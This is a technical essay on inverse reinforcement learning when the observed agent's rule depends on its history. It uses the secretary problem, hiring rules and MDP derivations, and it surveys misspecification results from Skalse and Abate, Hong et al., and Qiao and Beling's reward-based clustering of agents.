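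This looks like the successive non-candidate rule, but people with no memory of earlier candidates could produce the same pattern. Suppose two employers always use a cutoff, one with h = 3 and the other with h = 5, and the fourth applicant is a candidate. If the only earlier candidate was the first applicant, both employers are still searching, and the one with h = 3 accepts the fourth. If the third applicant was also a candidate, the employer with h = 3 has already stopped, and the other rejects the fourth. In the pooled data, acceptance falls from 50% to zero when the gap is short, although neither employer considers gaps. The same happens if one person changes cutoff from search to search. The explanatory variables in the regression by Zwick and colleagues were the stage of the search, the gap and the rate of candidates, so part of the effect may come from differences in cutoffs.

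A record in which the second applicant is a candidate would help to separate the two explanations. Both cutoff employers reject the second applicant anyway, so this doesn't change how often they accept the fourth. An employer who waits for two non-candidates in a row would reject the fourth, because no two consecutive applicants among the first three could both be non-candidates.

With practice, people can come close to optimal play if they see more than ranks. *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019) analysed 48,336 rounds of an online game by 6,537 players. Players opened up to 7 or 15 boxes of money and had to stop at the one with the most. They saw the actual amounts, which came from the same distribution in every round, so they could learn what counted as a lot. An optimal player who knew the distribution would win 62% of the 7-box games and 60% of the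 15-box games, compared with 41% and 39% for an optimal player who saw only ranks. The actual players started below the ranks-only figures, reached them by about the second game, and ended up within 5 to 10 percentage points of the maximum.

Goldstein and colleagues also compared several models of how players decided. In the best-fitting model for the first game, players stopped with a fixed probability for each box if its amount was the largest so far, whatever that amount was. By the third game, the best-fitting model was one in which players compared the amount with a threshold for that box, and a version of the count rule fitted worst. They did not test the successive non-candidate rule. Their result is of limited use for the standard problem, because players who see only ranks have no distribution to learn. Zwick and colleagues found no significant difference between the first 50 searches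 and the last 50.

At most amounts, players who had stopped too early in their first game but won anyway were also more likely to stop in their second game than players who had made the same mistake and lost. By the fifth game this difference had disappeared. An observer who pools a person's first few searches, as the Bayesian formula does, therefore assumes that one fixed policy produced them all, which may be false.

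### The search as an MDP

Qiao and Beling turn the secretary problem into an MDP by keeping only the candidates. In state s, applicant number s is a candidate, and the employer must choose between two actions, accept and reject. After a rejection, the next state is the position of the next candidate.

For the next candidate to come at position j, applicants s + 1 to j − 1 must all be non-candidates and applicant j must be a candidate. Each applicant i is a non-candidate with probability (i − 1)/i, independently of the others, and the product of these fractions from s + 1 to j − 1 collapses to s/(j − 1). Multiplying by 1/j for the candidate at the end gives

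p(j | s, reject) = s / (j(j − 1)) for j greater than s.

From position 4, for example, the next candidate comes at position 5 with probability 0.2 and at position 6 with probability 0.13. Over all positions after s, these probabilities add up to 1 − s/N. With the remaining probability s/N, no further candidate appears, so the applicant the employer just rejected was the best of all.

The model needs an end state to hold this remaining probability, but Qiao and Beling do not list one. They also allow j = s, which must be a slip, because the formula would then divide by zero at s = 1. In their version, accepting keeps the process in state s forever, so the employer keeps collecting that state's reward. It is simpler to let acceptance end the search and give its reward once.

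The optimal rule then follows from the Bellman equation. An employer who wants the best applicant gets a reward of s/N for accepting at s, since this is the chance that no better applicant follows. A search always ends, so the discount factor can be 1. The table shows the result for six applicants.

| Position of the candidate | Chance of success if the employer accepts | Chance of success if the employer rejects and then acts optimally |
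|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |

Accepting becomes the better action at position 3 and stays better from then on. The optimal rule is therefore a cutoff at h = 3, and it succeeds 42.8% of the time.

The transition formula contains s but none of the earlier candidates' positions. Whether candidates have been frequent or rare so far does not affect when the next one comes, though the students in Hong Kong seem to have believed it did. *Heuristic Solutions for the Best Secretary Problem* (Seong, 2025) proposes five rules that adjust their thresholds during the search and reports simulations in which they match or exceed the traditional optimal rules in stability and efficiency. In the standard problem, no such adjustment can raise the chance of hiring the best applicant above the optimum. Seong also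 simulates autocorrelated sequences, in which earlier applicants do provide information about later ones.

Leaving out the non-candidates is harmless only if the employer wants only the best applicant. Suppose the employer would be equally happy with the second best. Rapoport and colleagues report that the optimal rule for 100 applicants is then to reject the first 34, accept the next candidate, and from applicant 67 onwards also accept anyone who ranks second so far. This employer may hire a non-candidate, for whom the model has no state. An observer who uses the model to infer what the employer wants has therefore already assumed that the second best won't do.

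A trajectory in this model is a short list of positions and decisions, such as reject at 1, reject at 3, accept at 7. A search through 100 applicants contains only about five candidates on average, and fewer decisions if the employer stops early. The trajectory shows where the earlier candidates were, but the Bayesian formula scores each decision by the current position alone, so the earlier positions don't affect that decision's score.

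### Why two of the rules are not Markov policies

A Markov policy assigns one action, or one set of action probabilities, to each position. To show that it cannot express a rule, we only need to find two histories that lead to the same position but for which the rule gives different actions or probabilities.

Both rules have such histories at position 4. The first applicant is always a candidate, so if the fourth is also one, there are four possible sets of earlier candidates.

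| Earlier candidates | Probability | Count rule, l = 2 | Successive rule, k = 2 | Cutoff rule, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 1, 2 | 1/3 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 1, 3 | 1/6 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | Already hired at 3 | Reject | Accept |

Under the count rule, the employer rejects the fourth applicant if only the first was a candidate, and accepts if the first two were. Under the successive rule, the employer accepts if only the first was a candidate, because the second and third applicants are then two consecutive non-candidates, and rejects if the third was also a candidate. The state is 4 in every row, so a Markov policy must make the same decision in all of them and cannot express either rule.

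A random Markov policy cannot express these rules either. It can accept at position 4 with probability 0.6, but it cannot always accept there after one history and never after another. Boltzmann choice has the same limitation because it is a random Markov policy.

The same argument works for values other than 2. For any l of at least 2, a count-rule employer accepts the candidate at position l + 1 if all earlier applicants were candidates, but not if only the first was. For any k of at least 1, a successive-rule employer accepts a candidate at position k + 2 if the first applicant was the only earlier candidate, but not if the applicant just before was also a candidate. The argument fails only for values so large that the rule never accepts anyone before the last applicant, whom the employer has to hire anyway.

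The count rule with l = 1, however, is equivalent to the cutoff rule with h = 2. It accepts the second candidate, and the first applicant is always the first candidate, so it rejects at position 1 and accepts at every later position. The model can express any cutoff rule exactly, because a cutoff rule rejects at every position below h and accepts at every position from h upwards.

Qiao and Beling chose the problem because of this limitation. They state that neither rule is a policy of their MDP for general parameters, although a model with a far larger state space could express all three. They wanted to see whether rewards inferred with a model that cannot represent the agents would still help tell them apart. They had no records of individual people's decisions, so they simulated employers who followed each rule.

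An employer meets each position at most once in a single search. One trajectory therefore never shows two different actions in the same state, and the count rule with l = 2 looks the same as a cutoff rule whose h lies between the second and third candidates. Telling the two rules apart requires comparing several searches.

### When a history-dependent rule can still be optimal

Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is both deterministic and Markov. Backward induction proves this for the secretary problem. At position N, accepting and rejecting each have a fixed value, whatever happened before. Now consider an earlier position s, and suppose the best achievable value at each later position does not depend on history. Accepting at s gives a reward that depends only on s, and rejecting leads to later positions with probabilities that depend only on s. The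 better action at s is therefore the same after every history. The same reasoning applies to each earlier position in turn, back to the first applicant.

The proof works for any reward that depends on the position and the action. An employer with such a reward loses nothing by forgetting the earlier candidates, even if the goal is something other than hiring the best applicant.

They can, however, lose something by acting on them. If V and Q are the optimal values from the Bellman equation, then a rule that may use the whole history falls short of the optimum by

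V(s₀) − (value of the rule) = E[ Σ γ^t (V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)) ].

Each term is the value one decision loses relative to the best action in that state. No term can be negative, so the rule is optimal only if none of its decisions loses any value.

An employer who wants the best of six applicants and follows the count rule with l = 2 wrongly rejects a candidate at position 3, 4 or 5 whenever the first applicant was the only earlier candidate.

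| Wrongly rejected at | How often | Cost in chance of success | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 search in 6 | 0.108 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 1 search in 12 | 0.367 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 1 search in 20 | 0.667 | 0.033 |

The losses add up to 0.082, which brings the chance of success down from 42.8% to 34.6%.

The same rule might be optimal for some other reward, but only if accepting and rejecting have exactly the same value at position 4, because this employer sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects there. More generally, a history-dependent rule can be optimal for a reward on the original states only if, in each state where its choice varies with history, the actions it chooses between have equal value.

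This is a severe restriction. Suppose the employer's reward depends only on how the search ends, with no discounting. The count rule with l = 2 takes both actions at every position from 3 to N − 1, so the two actions must tie at each of them. Working backwards from N − 1, we find that accepting at any of these positions must be worth exactly as much as waiting for the last applicant. The rule is optimal only for an employer who, from the third applicant on, doesn't care when the search ends. Rewarding rejection as well allows more possibilities, but the ties remain. The count rule would be just as strict if the employer cared a great deal about when the search ends, so the indifference comes from the choice of states and isn't evidence about the employer.

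### Suboptimal, random and history-dependent behaviour

When an agent's actions don't match the optimal policy, an observer may conclude that the agent is irrational or makes random mistakes, but the agent could also be using its memory. An agent can have any one of these three properties without the others.

With six applicants, an employer who always uses a cutoff of 2 hires the best applicant 38.1% of the time, when 42.8% is possible. The rule is suboptimal for that goal, but it isn't random and doesn't use earlier candidates. Inverse reinforcement learning can find a reward that makes it optimal, such as 1 for hiring a candidate from position 2 onwards and 0 for any other outcome. The rule is suboptimal only if the employer wants the best applicant, and the observer doesn't know in advance whether that is the aim.

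The model that best described first-time players in the study by Goldstein and colleagues is random but does not depend on history. In the MDP of Qiao and Beling, its fixed chance of stopping at each box is a Markov policy with one probability per position. Random choice can also be optimal, since an agent loses nothing by choosing at random between two actions of equal value.

History-dependent behaviour can be optimal when two actions are equally good. With only two applicants, hiring the first and waiting for the second each secure the better applicant half the time. An employer who alternates between these choices from one search to the next follows a history-dependent rule and does as well as possible.

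The successive and count rules are history-dependent and, for an employer who wants the best applicant, usually suboptimal. Given the history, both are deterministic, but they look random to an observer who records only the position. Among searches that reach a candidate at position 4, the count rule with l = 2 accepts 60% of the time and the successive rule with k = 2 accepts 33% of the time. Both percentages come entirely from the random order of the applicants. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice would infer from the 60% that the employer slightly prefers to accept at position 4, and from the 33% that the employer moderately prefers to reject.

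## What the method returns when the agent's rule lies outside the model

Rules that use the past also occur outside the secretary problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) argues that people who demonstrate a task for a robot cannot avoid using their memory, because they draw on earlier actions and unrecorded preferences. The fitting procedure converges without any sign of this, and the reward it returns is for a different agent, one that has no memory and behaves like the real one on average.

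To see why, suppose the observer collects many searches. The average log-probability of the decisions in one search is

Σ N(s) Σ q(a | s) log p(a | s, r),

where the outer sum runs over the states and the inner one over the actions. N(s) is the average number of visits to state s, q(a | s) is the share of those visits on which the agent took action a, and p(a | s, r) is the probability that the assumed model gives to that action. The agent's history affects this expression only through N and q. The inner sum is largest when p equals q, so if some reward makes them equal in every state, the fit moves there as data accumulate. The Markov policy q is the Markov substitute for the agent's rule.

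*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is a maximum-entropy policy for some reward. The simplest such reward is the logarithm of the policy, r(s, a) = log q(a | s). For the count-rule employer with l = 2, who accepts 60% of the candidates at position 4, this reward is log 0.6 = −0.51 for accepting and log 0.4 = −0.92 for rejecting. Every state then has a value of zero, so the fitted employer has no reason to think ahead. The paper also notes that if the agent doesn't choose as the model assumes, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. An observer who checks the fit by comparing predicted and observed frequencies in each state will find perfect agreement, whether or not the agent uses its memory.

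### A memoryless agent with the same visits

Methods that match feature expectations reach a Markov substitute by another route. The occupancy measure d(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it visits state s and takes action a there. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that for every policy, however much of the past it uses, there is a Markov policy with the same occupancy measure:

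π̃(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s),

where d(s) is the sum of d(s, a) over the actions. With finitely many states, the argument is short. For any policy, with or without memory, the visits satisfy

d(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) p(s′ | s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. This holds because the environment picks the next state from the current state and action alone. Now replace d(s, a) by d(s) π̃(a | s). The result is a set of linear equations, one for each state, and the visits of π̃ satisfy the same equations. If γ is below 1 they have only one solution, so the two policies must have the same visits.

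Laroche and colleagues extend the theorem to infinite state and action spaces, where any discount factor below 1 is again enough. They also assume that the agent's memory resets at the start of each trajectory. An employer who learns from one search to the next has no single occupancy measure, but one Markov policy can still reproduce the average visits in a fixed set of that employer's searches.

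The example has one state and two actions, wait and stop. The agent waits n times and then stops. With n = 4 and γ = 0.95, the discounted number of waits is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ = 3.71, and the discounted number of stops is 0.95⁴ = 0.81. The substitute therefore stops with probability 0.81/(3.71 + 0.81) = 0.18 at every step. Its discounted number of waits is 0.82/(1 − 0.82 × 0.95) = 3.71, the same as the agent's.

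The two cooks nevertheless treat the egg differently. The real cook always waits four minutes. The substitute takes the egg out immediately 18% of the time, waits exactly four minutes only 8% of the time, and waits longer 37% of the time.

A method that matches visits or feature expectations can't tell the two cooks apart. The feature expectation is the sum of d(s, a) times the features of s and a, and the value of a policy is the sum of d(s, a) times the reward. Both cooks therefore have the same value under every reward that depends only on the state and the action. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for imitators still holds, even though the imitator may often serve raw eggs.

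The assumption about choice can also change the sign of the inferred reward. Suppose the cook's stopping probability is 0.18, β is 1, and the reward for stopping is fixed at zero, which removes the freedom that shaping leaves. A maximum-entropy fit then gives −0.11 for each wait, meaning that the cook slightly dislikes waiting but continues because of the bonus for randomness. A Boltzmann fit gives +0.08, meaning that the cook slightly enjoys waiting and stops by mistake. Neither reward includes anything that happens at the fifth look.

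The substitute also depends on the discount factor. In the egg example, it stops with probability 0.20 if later visits count fully and 0.03 if γ is 0.5, although the real cook behaves the same way in both cases. Methods that score each action separately usually weight every visit equally, so they give 0.20. In the secretary problem, discounting can reverse the apparent preference. With equal weights, the count-rule employer accepts 60% of the time at position 4. If each decision counts half as much as the one before, this falls to 43%, because the employer accepts there only in searches that have already included more decisions, and those acceptances therefore get less weight.

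### What whole trajectories would show

Anyone who looked at complete trajectories would soon notice a problem, because the substitute would produce three consecutive waits of exactly four minutes only about once in 1,850 attempts. A single trajectory is much less useful because, as Laroche and colleagues also prove, every trajectory the real agent can produce has a positive probability under the substitute.

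The difference between a history-dependent expert and a Markov substitute matters to an observer who cares about more than average return. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study experts whose attitude to risk shows in the whole distribution of their total reward. They measure the difference between two distributions as the average distance the outcomes of one would have to move to produce the other. In one of their examples, with three steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each, every Markov policy's distribution is at least 0.5 away from the history-dependent expert's. A Markov substitute for an investor who takes risks only after a loss could have the same average return but a different chance of ruin.

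Learning the full distribution can also require far more data than a short record provides. Lazzati and Metelli construct a problem in which any algorithm still makes a substantial error after (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 trajectories, where S is the number of states and H the number of steps. With 11 states and six steps, that is 99,999 trajectories. This result is for total variation, a strict measure that counts a slightly wrong total reward as completely wrong. With the less strict measure above, they can match the expert from a reasonable amount of data if the learner may use memory.

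### The count rule, position by position

For the secretary problem, we can calculate the substitute exactly. Under the count rule with l = 2, an employer still searching when a candidate arrives at position s has met one or two earlier candidates, and accepts only if they have met two.

Since applicant i is a candidate with probability 1/i, independently of the others, the first applicant is the only earlier candidate with probability

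(1/2) × (2/3) × … × ((s − 2)/(s − 1)) = 1/(s − 1).

Now let exactly one of applicants 2 to s − 1, applicant j, be a candidate as well. This replaces the factor (j − 1)/j in the product by 1/j, so it multiplies the probability by 1/(j − 1). Adding up over j from 2 to s − 1 gives

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(s − 2)) / (s − 1) = H(s − 2)/(s − 1),

where H(n) is the harmonic number, the sum of 1/i for i from 1 to n. Whether applicant s is a candidate doesn't depend on any of this, so the odds that the employer accepts are the ratio of the two probabilities,

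accept : reject = H(s − 2) : 1.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice takes the logarithm of these odds to be β times the difference between the value of accepting and the value of rejecting. The table compares the inferred differences, for seven applicants and β = 5, with the true differences for an employer who wants only the best applicant.

| Position | Share of candidates accepted | Inferred advantage of accepting | Advantage for an employer who wants the best |
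|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | As negative as the prior allows | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The employer follows the rule without error, yet looks almost indifferent from position 3 onwards. The acceptance rate rises very slowly after that, because harmonic numbers grow logarithmically. In a larger pool, it is only 82% at position 50.

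The observer can turn these differences into a reward by also assuming that only hiring a candidate earns a reward. There is no choice to observe at position 7, so the observer fixes the reward there at 1. Working backwards then gives rewards of 0.29 for hiring at position 6, 0.29 at position 5, 0.27 at position 4 and 0.21 at position 3. For an employer who wants to hire the best candidate, the rewards at the same positions would be 0.86, 0.71, 0.57 and 0.43. The inferred reward is by far the highest for hiring the last candidate, a preference that corresponds to nothing in the employer's rule.

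An observer who doesn't know β could also explain the data by supposing that the employer does want the best applicant but is careless. With β = 1.3, a Boltzmann employer with that goal would accept 51%, 57%, 64% and 72% of the candidates at positions 3 to 6, all within about four percentage points of the actual rates. But it would also accept 46% of the candidates at position 2, where the real employer never accepts anyone. When an agent is perfectly consistent at some positions and seems careless at others, this suggests that it is using something the model leaves out. A short record may not contain enough decisions to show this pattern.

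### The same rule with a different order of applicants

The acceptance rates depend on how often each history occurs, and so on the order in which applicants arrive. If applicant i is instead a candidate with probability pᵢ, still independently of the rest, the same derivation gives odds of accepting equal to the sum of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) for i from 2 to s − 1. The second column of the table uses the usual random order. In the third, the strongest applicants tend to apply first, so each later applicant has only a 10% chance of being a candidate. In the fourth, applicants tend to improve over time, and the chance is 50%.

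| Position | Random order | Candidates rare (10%) | Candidates common (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The employer uses the same rule throughout. But someone who sees only the search with rare candidates will conclude that the employer prefers to reject at all of these positions, while someone who sees only the random order will conclude the opposite from position 4 onwards.

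Telling the observer about the new order of arrival makes the inference worse. With seven applicants, an employer who wants the best gains 0.49 by accepting at position 4 when candidates are rare, because a better one will probably not come. The same employer gains 0.22 by accepting there when the order is random and loses 0.38 when candidates are common. The count-rule employer's acceptance rate moves the other way, from 18% to 60% to 67%, so an observer who correctly accounts for the order would have to explain each change by a change in what the employer wants. A reward is useful mainly because it should carry over to new situations, but the reward inferred here doesn't carry over when the order of arrival changes.

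### Which mismatches are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which differences between the agent's real behaviour and the assumed model are harmless. In their framework, the agent turns its true reward R* into a policy through a function g, while the observer assumes a different function f. With unlimited data, the observer infers some reward R that satisfies f(R) = g(R*). They call the observer's model robust to this mistake if every such R is equivalent to R*, and they define equivalence in two ways. The weaker standard requires R and R* to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, so the observer can predict which of any two policies the agent would prefer, even when both are bad.

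The results differ sharply between the three standard assumptions:

- If the observer assumes an optimal agent, no mistake at all is harmless, by either standard.
- If the observer assumes Boltzmann choice, the inferred optimal policies are right exactly when the real agent gives every action a positive probability and its most frequent actions in each state are the optimal ones. The frequencies need not follow the exponential formula.
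- By the stronger standard, a Boltzmann observer can afford to be wrong only about β, and a maximum-entropy observer only about the weight of the randomness bonus.

The condition for Boltzmann choice allows any pattern of mistakes, as long as the agent gets each decision right more often than it takes any particular wrong action. Skalse and Abate add that most sensible algorithms should also be able to handle actions the agent never takes, by treating them as very unlikely.

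The theorems assume policies that depend only on the current state, so they don't directly cover history-dependent rules. But the observer fits a Markov substitute for the agent's rule, and the same reasoning applies to that substitute. For an agent with memory, the inferred optimal actions are right if the agent's average behaviour in every state favours the optimal action. Whether this condition holds depends on both the rule and the environment, and an agent that acts sensibly in every search can still fail to meet it.

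The count rule with l = 2 and seven applicants nearly passes. An employer who wants the best applicant should reject candidates at positions 1 and 2 and accept them from position 3 onwards, and the substitute does the same except for a tie at position 3. The successive non-candidate rule with k = 2 fails because it accepts only a third of the candidates at position 4.

The inference can fail badly in larger searches. By the same kind of calculation, an employer with 100 applicants who follows the best version of the count rule, l = 4, accepts 41% of the candidates at position 38, where accepting first becomes optimal for someone who wants the best applicant. The rate doesn't pass 50% until position 93. An observer with unlimited data and a Boltzmann model would therefore infer a reward whose optimal policy is to reject everyone before position 93. That policy finds the best applicant about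 8% of the time, compared with 21% for the employer's own rule and 37% for the optimal cutoff.

### How large the error can become

Equivalence doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a completely wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error. To remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, they replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. They then scale both rewards to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result ranges from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for exactly opposite rewards.

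By this measure, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can go with large errors. In any model where the policy changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann choice and maximum entropy, no bound below 1 on the error holds, however small the change in the policy. This is because agents with opposite rewards can behave almost identically. An agent that slightly prefers turning right and one that slightly prefers turning left both turn each way about half the time.

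In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concede that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which few real agents are likely to have. But the theorem in the shorter paper still holds if small rewards are excluded by requiring every reward to have the same fixed size, because a reward can consist almost entirely of shaping and contain very little that affects behaviour.

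This worst case is relevant to history-dependent agents because averaging over histories pulls the acceptance rate towards one half, even if the agent has strong preferences and follows a strict rule. At position 3, the count-rule employer accepts exactly half the time. With 100 decisions there, the observed rate is typically five percentage points above or below that, so whether the observer infers a preference for accepting or for rejecting depends only on chance.

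The shorter paper has two further theorems, one about an observer with the wrong discount factor and one about an observer with the wrong transition probabilities. In both cases, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 is possible, however small the mistake. An error of 0.5 already means that the inferred and true rewards are nearly unrelated. Both theorems cover all three standard assumptions about choice, and the discount-factor theorem requires only that actions sometimes affect what happens next.

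A tiny mistake in the observer's beliefs can do a lot of damage. Adding a bet that wins or loses 1,000 with equal probability to an action changes nothing on average, so no behaviour can reveal whether the agent's reward includes it. But if the true probability of winning is 0.51 and the observer believes it is 0.5, the bet is worth 20 on average and can outweigh everything else in the reward. A mistake about the discount factor can have a similar effect, because shaping terms cancel only if the agent and the observer use the same discount factor, and a large enough potential magnifies any difference.

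These are worst cases over all possible rewards. A prior that makes huge, nearly cancelling terms unlikely would exclude many of them, and Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards as a possible solution, as long as the set still contains the true one. However, the kind of mistake they describe is realistic. The students in Hong Kong seem to have planned with different transition probabilities from the experimenters', expecting good flats to keep turning up at the same rate.

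Neither paper covers rules that depend on history. In the shorter one, policies depend only on the current state, and the longer one leaves environments with non-Markovian dynamics for future work. The positive results therefore apply only to the substitute, but the negative results still apply to observers of agents with memory, because a guarantee for all agents would have to include the memoryless ones.

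### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a more accurate model of the agent yields a more accurate inferred reward. They describe a reward by a list of parameters θ and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average drop in the log-probability of the agent's actions when the model replaces the agent's true rule.

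Hong and colleagues' first theorem is a negative result for any problem with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible agent that is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and for every reward, and for which those actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its maximum possible value. The agent differs from the model by having narrow spikes in probability density at the steering angles in the data. A spike can be very high and still contain almost no probability, so the two policies remain close while the likelihood of the data changes greatly. Hong and colleagues think such an agent is unlikely in practice. The construction isn't possible with only two actions, accept and reject, because a large change in the probability of an observed action is then a large change in the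 policy.

Their second theorem is more hopeful:

E[ |θ̃ − θ*|² ] ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the agent and the model),

where θ* is the true reward and θ̃ the inferred one. The average is over the states that the agent visits, and the model has to be accurate only for the agent's true reward. If the divergence halves, so does the bound on the error.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that exactly one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real problems, since shaping alone usually gives other rewards that fit equally well. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between parameters, because doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing any preference, while two tiny rewards are close together even if they are opposites. The second assumption is strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of every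 action to curve downwards everywhere as a function of θ, with curvature of at least c. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has led someone to choose it over vanilla, raising it further must not make them switch back. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption.

In their experiments, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, consistent with the hopeful result. They simulated several biases in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, and derived one more from records of human players. Their theoretical analysis covers two biases, a mistaken idea of how the environment works and too little concern for the future, and neither makes the agent's decisions depend on past events.

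The theorem doesn't cover history-dependent rules either, since it requires the agent's policy to depend only on the reward and the current state. The count rule also conflicts with the theorem's second assumption. An employer whose preferences change gradually must at some point switch from l = 2 to l = 3. The acceptance rates jump at that point, and a function that curves downwards everywhere can't jump.

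Measuring the model's error state by state also misses most of it. In the seven-applicant search, a Boltzmann employer who wants the best applicant and has β = 5 accepts 75% of the candidates at position 4, where the count rule accepts 60%. The divergence between these rates is only 0.05, so by this measure the model is nearly right. But the history fully determines the count-rule employer's decision, and the model's divergence from the actual decisions is 0.73. The remaining 0.67 is the uncertainty that knowing the history would remove, and no reward defined on positions can reduce it.

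### Agents that keep track of time

One extension does allow policies to depend on the whole history. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study agents whose preferences change over time. In their example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit that follows 30. The agent gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t), which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. Before buying, the agent values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks worthwhile. After buying, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would prefer to go home.

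Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to deal with this conflict. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never buys it. The naïve and sophisticated agents need only Markov policies, but a resolute agent may have to act differently in the same state depending on how much time has passed, as the cook with the egg does.

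One analysis determines exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour for noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents. It leaves the resolute case open because that agent's policy may depend on time. A weaker result covers all three agents. If an agent discounts the next step differently from some exponential discounter, then in any environment where actions affect the next state, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in this agent but has different optimal policies for the exponential discounter. The observer can't tell which of the two rewards is true, even with unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent chooses. Elapsed time is a very simple kind of memory, though, and the theorem does not cover an agent that counts candidates.

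A guarantee is also possible if the mismatch is small in terms of rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes only that some reward near the true one explains the agent's behaviour under the observer's model. The inferred reward then works in new environments about as well as the agent's behaviour warrants, apart from the usual error due to limited data. A wrong β is one such mismatch, since it only rescales the reward. For an agent with memory, some reward almost always explains the average behaviour, but nothing ensures that it is near the true one, as the employer with 100 applicants shows. The framework does not cover agents that always take the same action in a given state.

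*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) drops the assumed model of choice and learns to map behaviour directly to reward, using tasks in which the observer already knows the reward. If the training data include agents that use their memory as the employer does, the learned mapping could in principle recognise a count rule. Its input would have to be whole searches, because the acceptance rates at each position are the same for the employer and the memoryless substitute.

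## Using fitted rewards to tell agents apart

A fitted reward that misdescribes what an agent wants may still help an observer recognise the agent. An observer checking whether two trading accounts use the same algorithm, for example, doesn't need to know the algorithm's goal. In 2013, Qiao and Beling built a method on this idea for tasks such as sorting drivers into aggressive and defensive, grouping website visitors by what they click on, and noticing when a new algorithm starts trading in a market.

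The observer first builds one MDP for all the agents, then fits a separate reward function to each agent's trajectories, even if no policy of the MDP matches what the agent does. The fitted rewards for all the states form the agent's reward vector. If the observer knows which group some of the agents belong to, it can train a classifier on their vectors to assign new agents to a group. Otherwise it can cluster the vectors into groups of similar ones. Qiao and Beling used k-means clustering, which places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

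### The methods and the score

Qiao and Beling compared reward vectors with two simpler descriptions of an agent, the feature trajectory and the feature expectation. For the feature trajectory, they wrote the states and actions in each of the agent's trajectories as a list of numbers, in the order they occurred, and averaged the lists. They computed the feature expectation from the states alone.

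They also compared several ways of fitting the reward, including Gaussian process IRL and the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The projection version uses the gap between the agent's feature expectation and the learner's as the next reward weights, then blends the new policy with the earlier ones to shrink the gap.

To score a clustering, they used normalised mutual information (NMI), which they credit to Strehl and Ghosh. If X is an agent's true group and Y the cluster it ends up in,

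NMI = I(X; Y) / √(H(X) H(Y)).

The entropy H measures the uncertainty about a randomly chosen agent's group or cluster, and I(X; Y) is how much learning the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the group. NMI is 1 if the clusters match the groups exactly and 0 if they are unrelated, and renaming the clusters doesn't change it.

NMI is far from linear in the share of agents placed correctly. With two groups of equal size and errors spread evenly between them, placing 58% of the agents correctly gives an NMI of only 0.02. The NMI is 0.19 at 75% correct, 0.53 at 90%, and 0.81 at 97%.

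### Two groups on a grid

In the first experiment, two groups of 200 agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid. At each step an agent chose one of four directions or stayed put. The choice took effect with probability 0.65; otherwise the agent stayed where it was (probability 0.15) or moved in a random direction (probability 0.2). Qiao and Beling cut off every trajectory after six steps, because the groups are easy to tell apart once every trajectory reaches its destination. The table gives the NMI, averaged over 100 repetitions.

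| Trajectories per agent | Feature trajectory | Feature expectation | Projection method | Gaussian process IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.775 |
| 20 | 0.057 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.811 |
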